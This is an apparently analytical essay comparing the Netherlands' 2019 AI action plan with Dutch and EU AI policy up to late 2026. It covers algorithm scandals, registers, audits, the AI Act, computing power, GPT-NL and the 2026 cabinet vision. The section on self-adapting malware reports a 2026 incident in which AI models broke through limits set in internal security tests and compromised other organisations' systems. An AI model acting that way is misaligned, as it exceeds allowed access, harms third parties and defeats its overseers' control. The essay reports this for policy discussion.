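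The model was only one cause of the scandal. The law on repayments was harsh, and officials pursued whole groups of parents on weak suspicions without using a learning algorithm. Better rules for AI would have prevented only part of the damage. Two of the safeguards Dekker wanted, a right to human intervention and a ban on algorithms that adjust themselves, would not have applied, because they covered only fully automated decisions and an official looked at every application the model selected. Regular audits for discrimination would have been more likely to help, since the model used nationality as an explicit indicator.

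Existing law gave sufficient grounds to condemn both systems, which supports the cabinet's view that much of the necessary law was in place. But SyRI existed for about six years before a court stopped it, and the risk model ran for about as long before the benefits office stopped using it. The people affected could not object to a system they didn't know about, and no supervisor intervened in time.

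### The study of AI and public values

The WRR, the council that advises the cabinet, started its study of AI in the autumn of 2018. The cabinet expected it in 2020, but it appeared in November 2021, as *Opgave AI* ("Mission AI"). The council compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that changed society as a whole over decades. It therefore thought that dealing with risks one application at a time was not enough. It gave the government five tasks: to dispel myths about AI, to create the conditions in which AI works well, to involve citizens and their organisations, to regulate, and to decide on the country's international position.

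By the time the study appeared, the state had lost the SyRI case and the cabinet behind the 2019 plan had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A new cabinet responded to the study in the autumn of 2022. It agreed with much of the analysis and dealt with AI mainly through its general digital policy.

### Publishing the government's algorithms

Parliament wanted openness about algorithms before the plan existed. In June 2018 Verhoeven, the member who later asked for the AI programme, moved a motion on algorithms with a significant impact on citizens. The motion asked the government to aim to publish how they work, their source code and information about the data they use, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018). In the plan, the cabinet promised only to identify the arguments for and against publication.

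The childcare benefits scandal increased support for the idea. In January 2021 parliament asked for a public register of government algorithms, and the interior ministry opened one in December 2022 with about a hundred entries. Each entry describes what an algorithm is for, which data it uses and how people are involved in the decision. The register provides less than Verhoeven had asked for, because public bodies do not have to publish the source code.

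Registration was voluntary, and the register remained far from complete for a long time. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, reported that only 5% of the AI systems it had counted in central government were in the register. The government may therefore be using systems that citizens can't find there.

### Who supervises?

The cabinet had promised to investigate whether regulators were equipped to deal with algorithms, and the study was ready in December 2019. According to the covering letter, *Aanbieding onderzoek* (2019), the researchers advised against a separate algorithm regulator for the time being, and against a duty to report high-impact algorithms. They preferred an impact assessment, in which an organisation examines the risks before it uses an algorithm. They also found that nobody was yet systematically investigating the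 government's use of algorithms.

Utrecht University completed the impact assessment, which covers human rights, for the interior ministry in July 2021. It guides users of an algorithm through questions about the algorithm's purpose, data and workings, and the rights it might affect.

On supervision, the government eventually went further than the researchers had advised. In January 2023 the AP set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with a budget of €1 million for the first year. The department reports regularly on risks and brings supervisors together, but it cannot order another supervisor to act. Each remains responsible for its own field. For example, the health inspectorate still supervises medical software and the financial authorities supervise banks. The competition, financial, privacy and media authorities had already formed a joint platform for digital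 supervision in 2021. So the cooperation the plan called for did come about.

### What the Court of Audit found

The Court of Audit provides the best independent evidence on the government's own algorithms. In 2021 it published a framework for testing them that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security, and ethics. A year later it applied the framework to nine algorithms that public bodies were using. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. The Court chose the nine for their effect on citizens and companies, so the results cannot be generalized to all government algorithms.

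In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations in central government which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they reported 433. Because the organisations reported on themselves, they may have left out systems that they did not recognise as AI. Five years after Dekker's guidelines, which begin with awareness of risks, they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. This suggests that voluntary guidelines had not made even basic risk assessment routine.

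### From guidelines to the EU AI Act

The cabinet had always meant to leave rules for companies to the EU. Many firms work across borders, and Dekker thought that extra Dutch requirements would be ineffective and could obstruct the free movement of data. He wanted national legislation for the government itself, but the EU AI Act arrived before any general Dutch law of that kind.

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public bodies use to decide who can receive or keep essential benefits and who must repay them. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use the systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the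 systems in an EU database. The act makes several of the 2019 guidelines compulsory.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for AI used in areas such as benefits and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the act as adopted, public bodies have until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems they were already using. Member states had to appoint their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the Dutch government missed that deadline. In November 2024 the AP and the digital infrastructure inspectorate had advised the government on how to divide the supervision, proposing coordinating roles for themselves.

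The act would probably cover a model like the one for childcare benefits, which learned from data and helped decide whom the office investigated. It is less clear whether the act would cover SyRI, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the state maintained that SyRI was not self-learning. The state kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside the government could verify this.

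The plan arguably prepared these safeguards. In 2020 the cabinet told parliament that the Commission's first ideas for AI rules largely matched the Dutch guidelines, and that it would use its experience with those guidelines in the negotiations. The act also contains a provision similar to Dekker's proposal to let developers use sensitive data to counter discrimination. But the Dutch guidelines and the act both drew on the European ethics guidelines of April 2019, so Dutch influence may explain little of the resemblance.

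The argument that the safeguards came too late is stronger. The risk model and SyRI had been in place for years when the cabinet chose to start with voluntary guidelines, and five years later many public bodies still had not followed them. A cautious approach made some sense for companies with new products, but less for the state's own systems, which ministers could have inspected, published or switched off without waiting for EU rules.

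### Gatekeeper platforms

The cabinet was more definite about large technology companies. It wanted a European regulator that could impose obligations in advance on "gatekeepers", platforms on which consumers and businesses heavily depend. Under ordinary competition law, an authority usually has to prove abuse after it has happened, and the cabinet feared that by then the damage in a digital market would be hard to reverse. A platform with more data and computing power could also keep out a rival with a better algorithm.

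The EU's Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020, does what the cabinet asked for. The Commission designates companies as gatekeepers, mainly by their turnover or market value and their number of users. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own products above those of competitors, or combine personal data from different services without consent. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft were the first that had to comply, from March 2024. The Commission later added Booking, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

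The Netherlands had argued for such rules early, and did so with France and Germany during the negotiations. It also wanted lower thresholds so that the Commission could assess more takeovers by digital companies, but achieved this only in part. The act requires gatekeepers to inform the Commission of planned takeovers in the digital sector, but did not change the thresholds above which takeovers need its approval.

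## How do the plan's expectations compare with AI and Dutch policy in 2026?

The cabinet's expectations about AI are scattered through the 2019 plan, usually as a sentence or two justifying an action, and few have a date or figure. They are too vague to score precisely, but some are specific enough to compare with what happened.

### Dependence on a few winners

In 2019 the Dutch government saw "a real chance" that a winner-takes-most market would leave the Netherlands dependent on others, and the country did become dependent. In a December 2025 letter (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the government described the United States and China as investing very large sums to be first with a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) reports that the cabinet now wants access to advanced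 AI without relying on a handful of foreign companies.

The cabinet was less accurate about the market, because no single company dominates it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download. A Dutch firm can switch between American suppliers fairly easily, but that doesn't make it less dependent on the United States. In 2019 the cabinet worried mostly about platforms keeping rivals out because they hold the data. For companies trying to compete with today's leading models, the cost of computing power is at least as large an obstacle as access to data.

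Other countries also depend on the Netherlands, because ASML, a company in Veldhoven, makes the machines that manufacturers need to produce the most advanced chips. In 2019 the cabinet listed ASML with Philips and NXP as firms that intended to invest in European research programmes on AI. In 2026 the cabinet called ASML a "unique trump card" in the worldwide AI supply chain. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. ASML's position gives the Netherlands some bargaining power, but it doesn't provide Dutch hospitals or councils with a home-grown alternative to American models.

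### Computing power

The cabinet thought that the computing power available in the Netherlands and Europe "may not be sufficient" for its ambitions. This was correct but too cautious, and the response was small. The education ministry paid for the €18 million supercomputer, and the government would monitor whether supply kept up with demand. The plan's only computing action under its connectivity objective was to cooperate with other EU countries on supercomputing through the EU's Digital Europe programme.

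That action mattered more than its one line in the plan suggests. Digital Europe became a main source of money for EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, which is now helping to pay for an "AI factory" in Groningen. The factory combines a supercomputer for AI with a centre whose staff help companies, researchers and public bodies use it. In April 2025, Beljaarts, Bruins and Szabó (2025) informed parliament about the plans and funding in *Kamerbrief over uitkomsten verkenning AI-faciliteit in Nederland*, and attached a study of three policy options. EuroHPC selected the Dutch bid that October.

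The budget is about €200 million. The national government and EuroHPC each provide roughly €70 million, and the Groningen region adds €60 million from funds meant to strengthen its economy after decades of gas extraction. The total is about eleven times the price of the 2019 supercomputer, although it also covers the expertise centre. The new supercomputer was not yet in service in late 2026 and will probably be less powerful than planned. The cabinet intends to present a plan for the factory in early 2027, along with an estimate of how much computing power the country needs.

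In 2019 the cabinet counted commercial data centres among the country's strengths, and it saw AI as a way to relieve a crowded electricity grid. Since then, data centres' use of electricity, water and land has become contested. In 2022 the government temporarily stopped new "hyperscale" centres, the very large ones that cloud companies build, in most of the country. The European Commission now wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity. The Netherlands supports this, but Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland*, reported in July that the cabinet had not said how it would contribute. Its plans for data centres are due in the first quarter of 2027.

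### Mental tasks

The cabinet wrote in 2019 that earlier technologies had mainly taken over physical and routine work, whereas AI would also take on mental tasks. This was one of its best predictions. Language models now draft letters, summarise files and write software. In *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel*, Monterie (2026) reports that the cabinet is counting on AI for a substantial cut in central government staff, which it announced in October 2026. The government's own AI projects in 2019 included chatbots and software that made archives easier to search.

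The announcement is evidence of what ministers expect from AI. It doesn't show that the remaining staff will manage the work.

In 2019 the cabinet left open whether AI would increase or reduce the total number of jobs, and this is still unclear. In November 2026 the cabinet responded to advice on work and AI from the Social and Economic Council, through which employers and unions advise the government. Its response, *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), treats large changes as certain and discusses how to steer them, with attention to the quality of work.

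The plan did little to prepare for those changes. A footnote cites an estimate by the think tank DenkWerk that three million workers would need digital training within ten years, and that 40,000 to 45,000 people a year would have to retrain, at a cost of €6 billion to €7 billion a year. The cabinet remarked that more seemed necessary than it was doing. Its largest training measure, the short-lived personal learning budget, came to about 3% of the estimated cost.

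The advice on which skills to learn has also become dated. The cabinet wanted more young people to choose degrees in information technology, and gave "software developer" as an example of a new vocational qualification that included AI. Programming has since become one of the tasks AI does best. People who understand software may still be in demand, but the cabinet's assumption that there would always be too few of them is less certain than it seemed.

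### Fabricated audio and video

The cabinet also warned that AI could produce audio and video that was hard to tell from real recordings. In 2019, making a convincing fake usually took technical skill and a lot of footage of the victim. By late 2025, public tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 could generate realistic video with matching sound from a typed description.

The best-known Dutch case involved simpler material. Shortly before the general election of October 2025, it emerged that two members of parliament for the far-right PVV had been running a Facebook page with AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the largest left-wing party. One image showed him under arrest. The PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, apologised. Many viewers could probably tell that the images were fake, but the images were cheap to make and easy to distribute, which was enough to cause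 harm without the realism that the cabinet had worried about.

The cabinet still lists disinformation as a threat in 2026. The EU AI Act requires people and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but those who want to deceive voters are the least likely to comply.

### Malware that adapts itself

The plan's warning about malicious software that adapts itself has also come true. In November 2025, Google's security researchers described an experimental program that used a language model to rewrite its own code so that virus scanners would not recognise it.

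In a 2026 incident that went beyond the warning, OpenAI's models broke through the limits set for them during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked the government in September whether Dutch security law was ready for this. Nicolaï pointed out that malware normally has a maker who intends harm, while here the danger came from the behaviour of a private company's own system. The senator also asked which Dutch and European bodies had the power to investigate such a threat and stop it immediately.

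The two Dutch intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism also missed this. In December 2024 they judged that autonomous AI that could gain control over people was not a threat to national security for the time being. According to Nicolaï, they called the chance "very slight" and expected most of the danger to come from people who misuse AI on purpose. The Hugging Face incident weakens the assumption that a harmful cyberattack needs a human attacker, though it does not show that AI can gain control over people.

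### The missing language models

The 2019 plan's largest omission was the general-purpose language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text and can then translate, answer questions, summarise or write code without a separate program for each task. The plan mentions language as a field in which Dutch researchers were strong, and treats chatbots and translation software as separate applications. It describes opportunities sector by sector, with examples such as a program that finds leaks in water pipes and another that predicts when aircraft power units need maintenance. Each of these programs needs its own data and specialists.

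Because the plan expected each sector to need its own AI, the cabinet planned a round of talks on getting companies in the same sector to share data. The leading language models were instead trained mainly on text from the public internet, so the dispute moved from data sharing to copyright. The plan includes an action on the EU's new copyright rules, including those for automated analysis of texts and data, but it was a minor item in 2019. These rules later became central to arguments about whether AI companies may train on other people's work.

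The cabinet's help for small firms also assumed that a company would have to commission its own AI system. Regional hubs would give firms tools, workshops and vouchers for feasibility studies. After 2022, most firms could subscribe to a chatbot instead.

The plan gave computing power little attention for a similar reason. A model that finds leaks can run on modest equipment, whereas training a general model can occupy a large supercomputer for months. General models are also harder to supervise. The cabinet wanted checks on AI with a high impact in a particular use, but a general model has many uses, and one supplier's mistake can reach hospitals, schools and ministries at the same time.

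The cabinet deserves little blame for this forecasting error. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, eight months before the plan, but the text it produced was unreliable and few governments paid attention. Even the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. The cabinet's failure to correct the plan afterwards is harder to defend, because it had promised yearly revisions. A revision in 2020 or 2021 could have addressed GPT-3, which was far more capable than GPT-2.

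### GPT-NL

In November 2023, the Netherlands started building its own general language model, GPT-NL. TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF are developing it with €13.5 million from the economics ministry, which is less than the cost of the 2019 supercomputer.

The developers train the model from scratch, so they know what is in it, and use only data they have the right to use. Dutch news publishers agreed in 2025 to supply articles in return for a share of any revenue. The training ran on Snellius, the supercomputer from the 2019 plan, after SURF added newer chips. Snellius is probably the clearest case of a 2019 investment being used for a purpose the cabinet had not foreseen.

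GPT-NL cannot match the leading American models on such a budget, and its makers do not need it to. A council that wants to summarise objections or rewrite letters in plain Dutch may prefer a weaker model whose origins it can check and whose supplier falls under Dutch law. Trials with local councils have to show whether the model is good enough for this work. The case for GPT-NL is harder to make against a foreign open model, which a council can also run on its own computers, often with better results but less certainty about the training data.

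### From the 2024 vision to the 2026 vision

The Dutch government published its first policy specifically on generative AI on 18 January 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. The cabinet said the policy was needed because of the technology's scale, its rapid development and the ease with which anyone could use it. It wanted generative AI to serve well-being, autonomy, sustainability, prosperity, justice and safety. The accompanying letter linked the policy to the cabinet's existing digital policy and again required AI to respect public values at all times.

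Central government was stricter with its own staff at first. In December 2023 it told them that they generally could not use tools such as ChatGPT for work without a contract with the supplier. In April 2025 it switched to allowing such tools under conditions, including a prior risk assessment.

The Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy followed in July 2025. It covers all levels of government, from ministries to municipalities and water boards, which often buy or build similar systems separately. AI is the third of its six priorities, after cloud services and data. According to NL Digital Government, the government's digital policy website, a further vision on using generative AI models in government was due at the end of 2026.

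People outside government wanted more. In 2025 a private initiative called AI Plan published the *Nationaal AI Deltaplan*, named after the sea defences the country built after the 1953 flood. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer cites the Deltaplan alongside papers by Invest-NL and the AI Coalition. In June 2026 Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, published a policy paper on how politics should steer AI. The cabinet agreed in *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026) that the effects of AI would only grow and that the country had to keep control of them.

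On 6 November 2026, the cabinet responded to both the Deltaplan and *Europe2031*, a scenario about what could happen if Europe's AI strategy is not ambitious enough. *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026) highlights their shared message that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future.

The Dutch cabinet published its own vision the same day, in a 28-page letter titled *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Willemijn Aerdts, the State Secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty, presented it. The letter opens with the observation that AI is already changing society, the economy and national security. The cabinet singles out five sectors: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. The first four were already priorities in 2019.

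The vision also includes a plan for a digital marketplace where organisations can find tested AI applications and reusable components. The government wants public bodies to share the cost of AI by buying it together more often, and to spread solutions that have worked elsewhere. In 2027 and 2028, citizens will be able to discuss the opportunities and limits of AI with the government through an online platform.

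| | 2019 plan | 2026 vision |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Profit from AI and safeguard the public interests it affects | Use AI responsibly, keep access to advanced technology and steer the change according to public values |
| Money | About €45 million a year in existing spending, with very little new money | €120 million for an EU-wide AI project, available from 2027 |
| Computing | An €18 million supercomputer, monitoring and EU cooperation | The AI factory in Groningen; plans for computing power and data centres due in early 2027 |
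| Foreign partners | Among others Germany, France, Belgium, Singapore and the United States | EU countries, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea; "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China |
| Safety | Two studies, on national security and on cyber resilience | A programme for digital resilience and possibly an AI safety institute |

In 2019 the cabinet planned to explore closer cooperation with the United States on specific areas of AI, but in 2026 it is looking for "middle powers" to work with. Singapore is the only country outside the EU that it names as a preferred partner in both documents.

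The safety institute is still an idea. It would identify new risks early, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The cabinet's example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. An advisory report is due in December 2026. A Dutch institute would have to decide how much testing to do itself, because a small country may gain more from sharing the work with the British institute and the EU's AI Office than from repeating it.

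### A "toothless tiger"?

*Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the €120 million is the only amount in the vision and that the government had already set it aside in September. The cabinet acknowledges that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted and structural investment", but does not say how much. Dassen therefore called the vision a "toothless tiger" and argued that AI cannot be a top priority without a budget.

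The criticism resembles complaints that members of the governing parties made about the 2019 plan. It is largely fair, though the vision does not cover the whole budget. For growing technology companies, the cabinet points to a new agency for disruptive innovation and to the planned national investment institution, but the institution's money will also go to fields other than AI.

Aerdts defended the cabinet's approach by saying "We don't have to be able to do everything ourselves", as long as the country can decide its own direction. Under this approach, which the cabinet calls "open strategic autonomy", the Netherlands would keep enough of its own knowledge and capacity to retain access to crucial technology, without trying to make all of it. This is more realistic than full independence for a country of eighteen million people, and ASML gives other countries a reason to cooperate with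 the Netherlands.

Working with Canada, Japan and South Korea spreads the risk only in part, however, because they also use American AI. The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. Membership may secure supplies, but it ties the Netherlands more closely to the United States, the country it already depends on most.

It is also uncertain who will carry out the vision. In mid-November NPO Radio 1's *We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus* ("We are on an American AI drip") described the cabinet of Prime Minister Rob Jetten as close to collapse. A Dutch cabinet that has resigned normally leaves controversial decisions to its successor, and these could easily include where to build new data centres.
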